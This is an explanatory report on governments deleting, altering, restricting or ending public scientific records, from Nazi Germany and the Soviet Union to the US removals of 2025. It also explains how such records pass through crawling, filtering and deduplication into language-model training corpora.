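# Political Deletion of Public Scientific Records and Its Effect on AI Training Data

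## How do public records reach a language model?

If the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) deletes a web page about a vaccine's side effects, the page's address will no longer return any text, so a language model trained next year will learn nothing from it.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of their information from enormous collections of text. Some of that text comes from governments, including health advice, official statistics, court decisions, patents and publicly funded research. A public record here means text or data that a government publishes or funds and makes openly available. Governments can also withdraw or rewrite these records, which has drawn much more attention since January 2025, when US agencies began doing so on a large scale. Whether a removal changes what a model learns depends on how text gets from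 an agency's server into the model. That process has several steps, and a page can drop out at any of them for reasons unrelated to politics.

### Pretraining

Developers train a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, as Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, describe it. That body of text is the training corpus. For a document made of tokens x₁, x₂, … x_T, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the sum

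Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which is the log-probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it, added up over the document and then over the whole corpus. A document outside the corpus adds no term to the sum. The model may still pick up the same fact from other documents that state it, so a missing page and a missing piece of knowledge are different things.

After pretraining, developers train the model further on smaller, more specific datasets for tasks such as answering questions. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) calls this step post-training or fine-tuning. Public records matter mainly in pretraining, where the model gains its broad knowledge of the world.

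### One page's way through the pipeline

The CDC page's path into most open corpora starts with Common Crawl, a foundation that runs a crawler (an automated program that visits web pages and stores copies) and publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, who work at the foundation, put each snapshot at 2 to 3 billion web addresses and list GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM among the models that rely on its archive for web text. Hugging Face counted about 2.19 billion pages in the April 2026 snapshot.

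That is a sample of the web, far from a full copy. The crawler ranks sites by how well other sites link to them and limits how many pages it fetches from each host, so the CDC page can be missing from a month's snapshot even when anyone with a browser can read it. Paris and colleagues write that "if a URL is never fetched, no downstream filter can recover it."

Next, software strips away menus, banners and code to extract the main text. Many pages are dropped at this step. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026 and found that 112.7 billion of 194.9 billion page captures, or 58%, yielded at least 500 characters of main text. A page of vaccine advice should easily pass, but a page that consists of an interactive chart may well not, and agencies often publish official statistics in that form.

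Developers then filter the text they have collected. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model with a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, describes a fairly typical series of filters: a block list of malicious sites, a language detector that keeps only pages it confidently classes as English or Chinese, a classifier for sensitive content, and finally language models that grade the remaining text for quality. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports keeping roughly a quarter of FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that others had already selected for educational value, by requiring a score of at least 3. An explanatory page in full sentences probably does well on a test like that, while a bare list of links to datasets probably does badly. Filters can also remove health text unintentionally. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) cites an earlier study of C4, a widely used corpus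 drawn from Common Crawl, which found that filtering had disproportionately excluded some clusters of content, several of them about health.

Builders then deduplicate the pages, because the same page can appear in many snapshots and on other sites that copied it, and they want to count it once. The simplest form, exact deduplication, removes only identical documents. Most builders also remove near-duplicates, often with MinHash, which estimates the share of short word sequences that two documents have in common, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the sets of sequences in the two documents.

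Suppose the CDC page has 600 words and the agency changes one in the middle. With sequences of five words, each version contains 596 sequences and the two versions share 591, so the measure is 591/601, or about 0.98. Builders commonly set the threshold around 0.8. The pipeline therefore treats the old and new pages as the same document and discards one without regard to which is accurate.

Last, builders mix the surviving web text with other sources. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents one of the most open recent models. Its builders started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots covering 2013 to 2024, and ended with a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026) reuses that mix and lists its weights as 76% web pages, 13.6% scientific PDFs, 6.9% computer code, and small amounts of mathematics, preprints and Wikipedia.

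### How much of the web text is government text?

According to Common Crawl's own statistics, only 0.43% of the pages it captured in 2025 and 0.44% in 2026 had addresses ending in .gov or .mil. The share was 1.69% in 2014 and has stayed below 0.5% since 2017. Even so, one snapshot from early 2025 contained 12.0 million .gov pages from about 25,500 domains.

These two endings belong to the United States, where federal agencies, states and cities all use .gov. The figure therefore leaves out governments in every other country, which are harder to count. *MixtureVitae* (2025), an openly licensed corpus, required a list of address patterns such as government.nl and regeringen.se. Two of its builders then checked every domain on the list, partly because some spam sites pose as .gov sites.

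The numbers for health agencies are even smaller. In the December 2025 snapshot, the National Institutes of Health's domain, nih.gov, had 637,376 pages, or 0.029% of the total, according to Common Crawl's list of the 500 largest domains. The CDC's domain is not on that list, whose smallest entry has about 78,000 pages, so the snapshot held fewer CDC pages than that, or under 0.004% of the total. Common Crawl warns that the list tends to understate highly ranked sites because its crawler limits the load it puts on any one server.

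If .gov and .mil pages passed every filter at the average rate and were of average length, they would supply 0.44% of the web text in Olmo 3's mix. Web text makes up 76% of the mix, so these pages would account for about a third of one percent of the total, or roughly 20 billion of 5.9 trillion tokens. The true share may be higher if quality filters keep agency prose more often than other text, but they would have to keep it far more often for the share to be large.

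The total amount of text from a source is a poor guide to its influence, though. A model's answer to a question about vaccines depends on the text about vaccines, which is a much smaller pool. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) used a classifier to select the medical material in three large open collections, and it made up less than a tenth of each. Government pages also contain less AI text than commercial ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 5.8% of .gov pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, against 29.5% of .com pages. As the commercial web fills up with the output of earlier models, agency pages are among the remaining sources of mostly human writing for training new ones.

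### Curated collections

Public records also enter in bulk, without any crawler choosing pages one at a time. Builders like government text for a legal reason: US law places what federal employees write in the public domain, so nobody can sue over its use. The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte corpus that Kandpal and colleagues assembled entirely from public-domain and openly licensed text, leans heavily on it. Its 30 sources include:

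- openly licensed articles from PubMed Central, the biomedical archive of the National Institutes of Health
- every plain-text document that the US Government Publishing Office offers through GovInfo, its online service
- federal regulatory documents from Regulations.gov
- US patents and applications going back to 1782
- 40 million pages of US court decisions, plus 900,000 cases from 479 courts
- British parliamentary debates

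The corpus is enough to build a working model. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, and they performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size, which were trained on unlicensed web text with similar amounts of computation.

Other corpora add smaller portions of the same material to a web crawl. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such dataset, TxT360, in which Common Crawl supplies 4.83 trillion tokens, scientific papers 155 billion, court documents 16.7 billion and patents just under 5 billion. The share is much larger in Common Corpus, a multilingual collection of about 2 trillion tokens. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) classes more than 407 billion of those tokens, about a fifth, as "Open Government".

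The government share can be a fraction of a percent or a fifth, depending on which corpus a developer picks. Web crawls and curated collections also contain different records. The government part of Common Corpus consists of financial, legal and administrative documents, and Langlais and colleagues found that less than 2% of pages overlapped between their collection and the top 1,000 domains of FineWeb, a large corpus made from Common Crawl. If a crawl misses an ordinary page of health advice, the curated collections are unlikely to make up the loss, because they gather documents such as patents, court rulings and journal articles.

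Several curated collections depend on a single government-run service, such as GovInfo or PubMed Central. If that service closes or changes its holdings, the next edition of every corpus that draws on it changes too, but existing editions keep the text they have. The text in the Common Pile was gathered in late 2024, before the US removals began.

### What the companies disclose

All of these figures come from open projects, because the leading companies do not publish their training mixtures. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) collects some developers' statements about their 2024 models. Meta described the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.3 as "a new mix" of public internet data. OpenAI named broad categories of data for GPT-4o, including web pages and data from paid partnerships, but gave no proportions. The report on Qwen 2.5, from China's Alibaba, gave a total of up to 18 trillion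 tokens but no detailed list of sources. Liu and colleagues attribute the secrecy to business considerations, given how much such models cost.

Outsiders can only infer how heavily a commercial model relies on public records. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well models answer questions about public services, cites earlier experiments suggesting that gov.uk, the British government's website, is an important part of training corpora. The closed corpora behind commercial models probably resemble the open ones at least in starting from a broad web crawl, but their filters and weights could be quite different. Any claim that a given deletion has changed a given commercial model has to account for those possible differences.

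### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can also use a public record that its model never learned. In retrieval, the system looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model's parameters do not change. This lets a chatbot quote a page that an agency published that morning.

A deletion affects retrieval almost at once, but its effect on training takes months or years to appear. When a page goes offline, or the search index drops its stored copy, a retrieval system finds another page on the subject and answers from that. Training is slower because a model's data is collected before its release. Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024 with training data that ended in December 2023. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* dates from April 2026, and its web data ended in October 2025. A model that has already learned from the CDC page keeps what it learned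 even if the agency deletes the page, so deletion can only affect the training of models whose builders have yet to collect their text.

For a while, the same chatbot may give the old advice if it answers from its training data, and the new advice or none if the system runs a search.

### Four ways to interfere with a record

Deletion is the most visible action a government can take on a public record, but there are others, and each affects the training data pipeline at a different point.

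- Deletion takes an existing page, file or dataset out of public access: the CDC removes its page on side effects, and the address returns an error.
- Silent alteration changes a published page or dataset without a notice that says what changed: the page stays up, but the sentence on how rare the side effect is has gone.
- Restriction leaves the record in place and narrows who can reach it: the agency puts the data behind a login.
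- Termination ends a data collection, so that no new data will exist: the agency stops the yearly survey that the page's figures came from.

A crawler that requests a deleted page gets an error and stores no text, and anyone who compares two snapshots can see the gap. An altered page leaves no error or gap because the crawler stores it like any other update. Deduplication may then keep the altered version in place of the original.

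Access restrictions can keep a record out of training data while people can still read it. A crawler without an account cannot get past a login. Common Crawl's crawler also follows robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a site's owner wants crawlers to avoid. An agency could use that file to keep its whole site out of future snapshots without changing what the public sees. Such restrictions are already common across the web, mostly for commercial reasons. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that websites' terms of service restrict the crawling of 45% of C4.

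The effects of terminating a survey take the longest to appear. The last edition stays online and in the training corpora, and for a year or two nothing looks wrong. But five years later, that edition will still be the newest one in a new model's training data, and the model may well give its figures as current.

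## Which states have removed scientific information, and what survived?

Governments destroyed, hid and rewrote scientific records long before language models existed. The older cases are useful because enough time has passed to see which records were recovered and who had kept copies.

### Burned files and a hidden census

The physician Magnus Hirschfeld founded the Institute for Sexual Science in Berlin in 1919. It was one of the first research centers on sexuality and an early provider of medical care to transgender people. On May 6, 1933, about three months after Hitler took power, members of the German Student Union looted the institute, and Nazi stormtroopers looted it again later that day. On May 10, students burned what had been taken from the institute, along with thousands of other books, in a Berlin square while Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, gave a speech. The students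 said they wanted to purge "un-German" writing. Estimates of the size of the institute's library range from about 12,000 to 20,000 volumes.

Hirschfeld's printed books and journals survived because other libraries owned copies. The institute's photographs, letters and case files mostly existed in a single copy, and most are gone. Karl Giese, the institute's archivist and Hirschfeld's partner, got some material out to Brno in Czechoslovakia, but he died in 1938 and most of that material disappeared too. A few of Hirschfeld's papers turned up decades later in Vancouver, among the belongings of Li Shiu Tong, another of his partners.

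The Soviet government suppressed its 1937 census but kept the tables. The count, taken on January 6, found 162 million people, although Stalin had publicly claimed 168 million for the end of 1933. The famine of 1932 and 1933 accounts for much of the gap. The census also found that religious believers were still a majority, though the state was officially atheist. In September 1937 the government annulled the census, claiming it contained gross errors of method. Police arrested the statisticians in charge, and several were shot. A new census in 1939 gave 170.6 million and left out the question on religion; historians regard its results as partly falsified. The only copies of the 1937 tables stayed in closed state archives until about 1990, when researchers began to publish them.

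In August 1948 the Soviet Communist Party backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the theory of genes. Ministries then dismissed geneticists and withdrew genetics textbooks, and laboratories destroyed their stocks of fruit flies. Published research survived in foreign journals, so Soviet biologists could resume work in genetics after Lysenko's fall in the mid-1960s, but they had lost the experiments they would have done in the meantime.

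### Closed libraries and climate pages

Democratic governments have often given administrative reasons for more recent removals. Between about 2012 and 2015, Canada's fisheries department, under Stephen Harper's Conservative government, closed seven of its eleven libraries. The government said that few outsiders visited them, that closing them would save money, and that the holdings were duplicates or already digitized. Scientists who used the libraries described old reports going into dumpsters.

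Much of what such libraries hold is grey literature, reports that an agency printed in small numbers and no publisher sold. A "duplicate" may therefore be one of two or three copies in existence. The department released no full list of what it threw away, so outsiders can't check the government's claim or the scientists' fears.

On April 28, 2017, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took down its main climate change pages, saying it was updating its website to reflect the approach of its new leadership under President Donald Trump. Most of the text stayed available to the public because the agency kept a frozen copy of its site from January 19, 2017, and libraries and volunteers had made their own copies. But for almost four years, visitors to the usual address found a notice instead of an explanation of climate change, until the Biden administration put a climate site back in March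 2021.

### Death counts in Brazil and Russia

On June 6, 2020, when Brazil's COVID-19 outbreak was already the second largest in the world, the health ministry stopped publishing cumulative totals of cases and deaths. It then published only the figures for the previous 24 hours, according to The Asian Banker's *Brazil resumes publication of coronavirus data after court order*. DW's *Court rules Brazil must share virus data* (2020) reported that the ministry also deleted large amounts of earlier data. President Jair Bolsonaro presented the change as an improvement in reporting. The government said it wanted to "refine" the data, according to Privacy International's summary, *Judge orders Brazilian president to resume publishing health data*.

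Three political parties, the Sustainability Network, the Communist Party of Brazil and the Socialism and Freedom Party, took the government to the Supreme Court. Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered the ministry to restore all the COVID-19 data, partly because health planners needed the earlier figures for comparisons and projections, according to JURIST's *Brazil top court orders government to restore COVID-19 data amid cover–up controversy* (2020). The official site resumed showing cumulative totals and state breakdowns on June 9, according to a Reuters report published in Daily Maverick as *Brazil restores detailed COVID-19 data after Supreme Court ruling*. The restored series didn't quite match the old one because the ministry also changed how it tallied deaths, as the Associated Press noted in The Times of Israel's *Brazil obeys court order to resume providing virus data* (2020).

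A missing total of this kind is easy to rebuild. If Cₜ is the total up to day t and dₜ is the number of deaths reported that day, then

Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + dₜ,

so anyone who had noted the total for June 5 could carry on from there with the daily figures. Brazilian news organizations published their own counts from other sources in the meantime, one of which stood at 37,312 deaths. The whole gap lasted about three days, so Common Crawl's monthly snapshots could easily contain no trace of it.

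Russia's withdrawal of statistics has gone on much longer. Between May and July 2025 the federal statistics service, Rosstat, gradually stopped publishing nearly all key demographic figures, according to Meduza's *No births, no deaths, no data* (2025). It first dropped up-to-date regional counts of births, deaths, marriages and divorces, then in late June refused to release final mortality data for 2024. Its next monthly report was the first without any figures for births, deaths, migration or total population, according to The Moscow Times' *Rosstat Stops Publishing Monthly Population Data Amid War Deaths, Demographic Crisis* (2025).

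Other agencies have done the same. By August 2025, the Russian data project To Be Precise had counted 140 datasets that federal agencies had removed that year and at least 425 indicators that they had stopped updating, according to Russian Life's *Vanishing Numbers in Russia* (2025). By December, its count of removed datasets had passed 300, according to the blog Window on Eurasia (2025). Some of the largest closures came in 2022 and 2023, when the customs service closed detailed trade statistics and the Social Fund took down detailed figures on disability.

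The mortality data had a use that the Russian government had reason to dislike. The statistician Dmitry Kobak and colleagues had taken the figures for 2022 and 2023 and estimated how many Russians had died because of the war against Ukraine, and their work supported Meduza's own estimates. The method is roughly a subtraction:

excess deaths = recorded deaths − expected deaths,

where the expected number of male deaths comes from earlier years and from the death rates of women of the same age. An epidemic raises deaths among both sexes, while the war has killed mostly men. Without the recorded deaths for 2024, nobody can do the subtraction for that year.

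Concealing war losses is therefore the obvious motive, and the timing fits, but this is still an inference. Russia also has a demographic crisis that a government might want to hide even in peacetime, which would explain the missing birth figures better than the war does. Russian officials still register births and deaths, so the figures probably exist, and a later government could publish them, as researchers eventually published the 1937 census.

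### What makes a removal politically directed?

Every government deletes web pages, and most deletions are routine maintenance. Calling a deletion politically directed means claiming that someone with political power, or someone acting through them, caused it, and that they did so because the record bore on a political dispute. The second claim implies that they would have left the record alone if it had only been slightly wrong or out of date. Either claim can rest on documents or on inference.

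The EPA's announcement documents both the decision to remove its climate pages and the political motive. In Brazil and Russia, officials plainly made the decision, but the political motive is inferred. In Canada, the motive is disputed because closing libraries does save money.

A government's stated reason for removing information is less convincing if it didn't require the removal. Brazil's ministry could have left the old totals online while it refined its counts, so its explanation is weak. Canada's fisheries department could have published a list of duplicates before discarding any. These failures suggest a motive but fall well short of proving one, because officials also do careless things for mundane reasons.

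In the next two cases the test matters more, because people have alleged censorship in both and the evidence is mixed.

### The Wuhan sequences

In March 2020, researchers at Wuhan University deposited raw genetic data from COVID-19 patients in the Sequence Read Archive, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health. In June they asked the archive to withdraw the data, and it did so within a day. The virologist Jesse Bloom noticed the gap about a year later. In *Recovery of Deleted Deep Sequencing Data Sheds More Light*, Bloom (2021) recounts that another team had published a table of all the coronavirus sequencing data in the archive as of March 30, 2020. The Wuhan project made up 241 of the table's 282 entries, but a search of the archive found none of those 241.

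The archive had also stored its files on Google's cloud servers, at addresses with a predictable pattern. Bloom put the entry numbers of the deleted files into that pattern and downloaded 97 of the 99 files from patient samples. Other people then supplied the last two from copies downloaded before the withdrawal. Bloom used these files to reconstruct 13 partial virus sequences from the early outpatients. The Wuhan team had already published the mutations in a table in its paper in *Small*, a chemistry journal where virologists had overlooked them.

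Bloom's first draft alleged that the researchers had deleted the data to obscure its existence. One ground for suspicion was that China's State Council had ordered central approval of all publications about COVID-19 in early March 2020. Another was that the researchers' explanations were inconsistent. They told the archive that they were updating the data and had submitted it to another website. *The Data are Insufficient to Confidently Root the SARS-CoV-2 Phylogenetic Tree* (Bloom, 2025) reports that they never updated it and submitted it elsewhere only in July 2021, after Bloom's draft had appeared. The Chinese government then gave a different explanation, saying that the journal had accidentally cut the paragraph about where to find the data and that the researchers took this to mean they should delete it.

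Several facts support the second account. According to Débarre and Hensel's 2024 preprint, the journal's publisher, Wiley, confirmed that the paragraph went missing in copy-editing. The researchers who asked for the withdrawal on June 16 had received their proofs between June 9 and 12. They had also posted their paper and deposited the data after the State Council's order, which would be odd if the order had silenced them. A week after the withdrawal, *Small* published a fuller table of their mutations than the one in their earlier draft, which is hard to reconcile with a cover-up.

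The deletion was also partly the archive's mistake. According to Débarre and Hensel (2025), in *A Critical Reexamination of Recovered SARS-CoV-2 Sequencing Data*, a withdrawal should only have hidden the files from search results, but the archive deleted them. They add that the outpatient samples dated from January 30, 2020, and that Bloom's analysis already included 507 full genomes from before February, so the recovered fragments could reveal little about how the outbreak began. Bloom disputes that conclusion, replying that all the major studies of the virus's early family tree rely heavily on samples from January and February.

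No document in either side's account shows an official asking for the withdrawal, so the claim of political direction is unsupported. Some doubt is still reasonable because the explanations don't match, and Scientific American's *Deleted Coronavirus Genome Sequences Trigger Scientific Intrigue* reported in 2021 that the reason for the request was not fully clear. But researchers who want an archive to clean up their records may well give the first reason they think of. On the present evidence, the researchers withdrew their own data and the archive made the result worse.

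### The CDC's figures on defensive gun use

In December 2020 the CDC's web page *Firearm Violence Prevention* gave a range of 60,000 to 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year in the United States. A defensive gun use is the use of a gun to protect oneself, other people or property. For the range, the page cited a review of research that the CDC had commissioned, the Institute of Medicine's *Priorities for Research to Reduce the Threat of Firearm-Related Violence* (2013). In 2022, under the Biden administration, the CDC removed both the range and the link to the review. The University of North Texas's web archive has a copy of the earlier page.

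Much of the background is documented in the agency's emails, which a lawyer for a gun owners' association obtained through a freedom of information request. The Reload, a news site that covers gun policy, reported on them in December 2022. Three campaigners had lobbied the agency: Mark Bryant of the Gun Violence Archive, Devin Hughes of GVPedia and Po Murray of the Newtown Action Alliance. The White House and the office of Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, helped them reach senior CDC officials. Bryant complained to the agency that the 2.5 million figure "has been used so often to stop legislation", and asked it to remove the figure until a panel could design a fairer survey.

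The CDC's specialists turned the request down at first. In August 2021 Linda Dahlberg, a senior adviser in the violence prevention division, wrote that they stood behind the page, which did little more than note that estimates vary with the method. The campaigners had a half-hour video meeting with the agency on September 15, and in December a CDC official told them that edits were on the way. In a draft reply to a reporter that it never sent, the agency later wrote that the range was so wide that it might raise more questions than it answered, and that the fact sheet needed to be short.

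The campaigners had a scientific case. The 2.5 million figure comes from a survey that the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz published in 1995, which scaled up its answers to about 200 million adults. If one respondent in a hundred wrongly reports a defensive use, the estimate rises by two million. The Trace (2022), a news outlet that covers gun violence, cites David Hemenway of Harvard, who objected that the survey implied about 845,000 defensive uses in burglaries in a year with fewer than six million burglaries. Victims would have had to use a gun in at least one burglary in seven, although most burglars break in when nobody is home.

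The Trace also objects that only about 42% of adults owned guns. This objection seems weaker, since a survey that samples owners and non-owners in the right proportions can represent all adults.

The campaigners' alternative, the Gun Violence Archive's count of 2,000 or fewer defensive gun uses a year, is too low. It includes only incidents in news or police reports, and Dahlberg had pointed out that many cases appear in neither.

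The campaigners' political motive and the political help they got in reaching the agency are documented, but the motive of the CDC's managers is not. Nobody has produced a transcript of the meeting, and the agency blacked out 18 of the 131 pages it released. The managers may have been honestly persuaded that the top figure was bad. But the agency's specialists had already considered and rejected the main criticism, and the released emails contain no attempt to consult anyone on the other side, including Kleck. Correcting one bad estimate also didn't require removing the low estimates and the link to the review. Political pressure is the more likely explanation, though this is a weaker conclusion than the charge of censorship that Republican senators made in a December 2022 letter, published by Senator Grassley's office.

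The CDC restored the range in August 2026, under the second Trump administration, according to *CDC Restores Basic Armed Citizen Data* (2026) in the National Rifle Association (NRA) magazine American Rifleman. The CDC first restored the old figures. In September, NRA-ILA (2026), the association's lobbying arm, quoted a passage from the 2013 review that puts survey estimates at "about 500,000 to more than 3 million". By November 30, the CDC's *About Firearm Injury and Death* gave a range of 500,000 to 2.5 million, attributed to the same review.

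The low end of the new range is more than eight times the old one, so readers no longer learn that some estimates are far lower. The timing doesn't prove that the NRA's lobbyists caused the change, and the same standard should apply to them as to Bryant. The CDC disclosed the update in a footnote with a link to older versions, but the page still gave its last update as February 18, 2026, months before the new range appeared. The August and November versions probably differ by little more than a number and a footnote, so deduplication could discard either one.

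### Which records came back?

Records disappeared permanently when only one copy existed, as with the Berlin institute's case files and possibly some of Canada's fisheries reports. Archives also can't fill the gap in Soviet genetics between 1948 and the mid-1960s, because the research was never done. Printed books, journal articles and popular web pages survived much more often, because libraries, web archives or foreign scientists already had copies.

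How long it took to recover a record depended mostly on who held the copy. Brazil's health ministry still had its totals, and a court could make it publish them within days. The Wuhan files remained on a commercial server for a year before anyone looked for them there. The EPA's climate pages and the CDC's gun figures returned to the official sites only after a change of president, although the old versions were always available to anyone who knew where to find them.

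Unpublished statistics are the hardest to protect because outsiders never had a chance to copy them. A web archive can preserve the 2023 edition of Russia's mortality data, but the 2024 data, if it survives, is only in the files of the government withholding it. The 1937 census was in roughly the same position.

These cases probably make recovery look more common than it is, because they exclude removals that nobody noticed. Bloom came across the Wuhan data only because another team had listed its entry numbers in a table before the withdrawal. A Google search for the project's number found only that table.

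## What has the US government removed or altered since January 2025?

Most of the early removals followed from two executive orders that President Donald Trump signed on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Executive Order 14168, whose title begins "Defending Women from Gender Ideology Extremism", made it US policy to recognize two sexes, male and female. It also required agencies to remove every statement, form or other message that promotes "gender ideology", roughly the view that a person's own sense of gender can replace biological sex as a category. Executive Order 14151 ended federal programs for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president called wasteful and discriminatory.

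The detailed instructions came from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. On January 21, OPM's *Initial Guidance Regarding DEIA Executive Orders* (2025) told agencies to act promptly to close their diversity offices. Eight days later, *Initial Guidance Regarding President Trump's Executive Order Defending Women* (2025), by OPM's acting director, Charles Ezell, told them to end programs that spent public money on gender ideology. Agencies had until 5 p.m. on January 31 to take down any website or social media account that promoted gender ideology and to replace "gender" with "sex" on their forms, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's first ruling in a lawsuit over the removals, *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* (2025).

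That left agencies two days to search very large websites. The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took down pages and datasets without warning. The CDC then posted a notice that its website "is being modified to comply with President Trump's Executive Orders". The CDC thus gave the president's orders as its reason, whereas readers have to infer political direction in the cases of Brazil's death totals and Russia's mortality data.

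Many of the missing pages covered HIV, contraception, fertility treatment, teenagers' health and clinical trial design, and had little to do with gender identity. Staff had two days to comply, so they probably removed any page that contained a suspect word and planned to sort out the details later. Becker's Hospital Review's *Court finds HHS wrongly scrubbed agency webpages* notes that some pages soon returned with certain words removed.

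The administration presented all this as a correction. Executive Order 14168 described federal policy based on the truth about sex as critical to scientific inquiry and trust in government. In September 2026, White House spokesman Kush Desai gave a broader defense, saying the administration wanted health data to "actually reflect reality" and refused to spend taxpayers' money on "ideological pet projects" (quoted in Zapler, 2026, *Trump escalates war on federal data*). Those reasons could justify rewording a page about gender, but they are a weak justification for taking a page on treating chlamydia offline, since an agency could have edited it instead.

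### The doctors' lawsuit

Doctors for America, a nonprofit of physicians and medical trainees, sued OPM, the CDC, the FDA and their parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), on February 4, 2025. To sue, it had to show that the removals had harmed at least one of its members. Stephanie Liou, who works at a high school in Chicago, would have used the CDC's pages to respond to a chlamydia outbreak there. Reshma Ramachandran of the Yale School of Medicine said that looking for substitutes took up time in 20-minute appointments.

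Judge John Bates found this sufficient and, on February 11, ordered the agencies to restore the listed pages and datasets to their January 30 versions by midnight. The temporary order covered only the resources the doctors had asked for and others they relied on that the agencies had removed or substantially changed without adequate notice or explanation.

The agencies complied but added a disclaimer to the restored pages. According to *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*, a case history by legal researchers at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the disclaimer described information on the pages as "extremely inaccurate" and disconnected from the biological reality of two sexes. A training corpus could therefore contain the CDC's medical advice together with the government's statement that it is wrong, depending on how a crawler's software extracts the main text.

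The government mainly argued that courts should not review how an agency runs its website. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed in March, argued that when HHS maintained its own sites, it issued no "orders" that a court could review. It also argued that HHS hadn't violated the Paperwork Reduction Act "by simply making information unavailable to the public". That act requires agencies to give adequate notice before they substantially change or end a significant information product. The brief cited Supreme Court rulings on government speech, the principle that a government may choose which views it expresses.

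Bates rejected most of this on July 2 and ruled for the plaintiffs on two of three counts. He found that OPM had exceeded its legal powers by telling other agencies what to take down. He also found its memo and the HHS guidance that followed arbitrary, because they gave staff two days or less and no detailed reasons. Bates wrote that an executive order "does not absolve agencies of their obligations to follow the law". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) vacated the memo and sent the matter back to OPM. It left the disclaimers in place because the doctors hadn't shown that a disclaimer injured them.

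The plaintiffs then listed 222 websites that they relied on. According to OPM's *Defendants’ First Compliance Report* (2025), the order required agencies to restore those they had removed or substantially changed because of the memo or the HHS guidance. The restoration took until December 12. Doctors for America's *Federal Government Restores Access to Critical Public Health Data* (2025) counts 195 restored websites containing thousands of pages. The order probably did not cover the other 27 because the agencies had left them alone or changed them for other reasons. The government did not appeal by the deadline and paid $55,000 toward the plaintiffs' legal costs. The court's docket, which the Clearinghouse last updated in July 2026, shows no filings after the December report.

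The doctors won, and nearly everything they asked for was restored. But the ruling was about procedure and left Executive Order 14168 in force. OPM has since issued new guidance that "fully replaces and supersedes" the January memo (OPM, *Exhibit O to Gleklen Declaration*, 2025). An agency that gives proper notice and a reasoned explanation could quite possibly make many of the same changes again and survive a lawsuit.

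A restored dataset can also be out of date. The CDC restored its Social Vulnerability Index, which helps local officials plan for disasters, on the day of the February order but no longer updates it.

### How much has gone?

Published totals range from 28 to about 8,000, mainly because people have counted different things.

The largest number is a count of web pages. In early February 2025 The New York Times found that agencies had taken down more than 8,000 pages in a few days, about 0.1% of all federal pages. More than 3,000 were from the CDC and about as many were from the Census Bureau. The percentage looks plausible because it implies about 8 million federal pages, and a single Common Crawl snapshot from that period held 12.0 million .gov pages, including those of states and cities. But the figure is for a single point in time, and many of the pages later came back. Talking Points Memo's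 *A Shortlist of Federal Data the Trump Administration Has Tampered With* gives the early tallies as about 8,000 pages and 3,000 datasets "taken down or modified", which is even less precise because it combines removals with changes.

Most reports of 3,000 lost datasets go back to data.gov, the government's catalogue of its data. Its home page displays a running total, which fell by 2,000 to 3,000 in the first weeks of the new administration. That total can only show a net change:

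change in total = entries added − entries removed.

A drop of 3,000 entries could mean that agencies removed 3,000 and added none, that they removed 10,000 and added 7,000, or that someone reorganized a server. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab saw the catalogue's total rise by 6,000 in one month of early 2025 and fall by 2,000 in the next, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?*. A drop of 3,000 is between those two changes in size. The catalogue also counts files and parts of datasets as separate entries, so a single edition of the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, could appear as hundreds of entries.

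A better method is to list a site's datasets before the change and look for each one afterwards. Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University, and colleagues did this by comparing the CDC's data portal with its contents on January 1, 2025. Public Health Post's *Why Is Federal Health Data Disappearing?* (2025) reports that 203 datasets disappeared between January 21 and February 11, and that the CDC lost nearly 13% of its online datasets. The researchers also looked at the two previous changes of president, when data on gender was left alone, so routine cleanup by a new administration is an unlikely explanation. Some of the datasets have since returned, so the 13% figure covers only the initial loss.

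Christopher Marcum, a former senior statistician in the White House budget office, produced the best estimate of lost access across the whole government. *The Integrity of Public Access to Federal Data* (Marcum, 2026) drew on archives, news reports, government sources and interviews with experts. In its summary *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions*, the Data Rescue Project, a volunteer group that copies federal data, gives Marcum's total as roughly 3,000 to 4,000 datasets removed from public access. Volunteers had saved some of them, and the status of others is unknown. The total's similarity to the data.gov figure may be a coincidence.

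Marcum also found that agencies had often removed the tools for using data while the data stayed available. One example is EJScreen, an EPA map that let people look up pollution and demographics in their neighborhood. Its loss greatly affects people who can't process the raw files, but it probably has much less effect on AI training data, because crawlers get very little text from an interactive map.

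The smallest totals come from the Federal Data Terminations Tracker at dataindex.us, a monitoring project linked to the Federation of American Scientists. The tracker counts whole data products that will have no future editions, and each needs primary evidence, such as an agency's notice or a regulatory filing. By July 2026 it had counted 28 terminations. Zapler gives its total as 38 in mid-September. Some of the ten added may be older terminations, since the team adds those as it confirms them.

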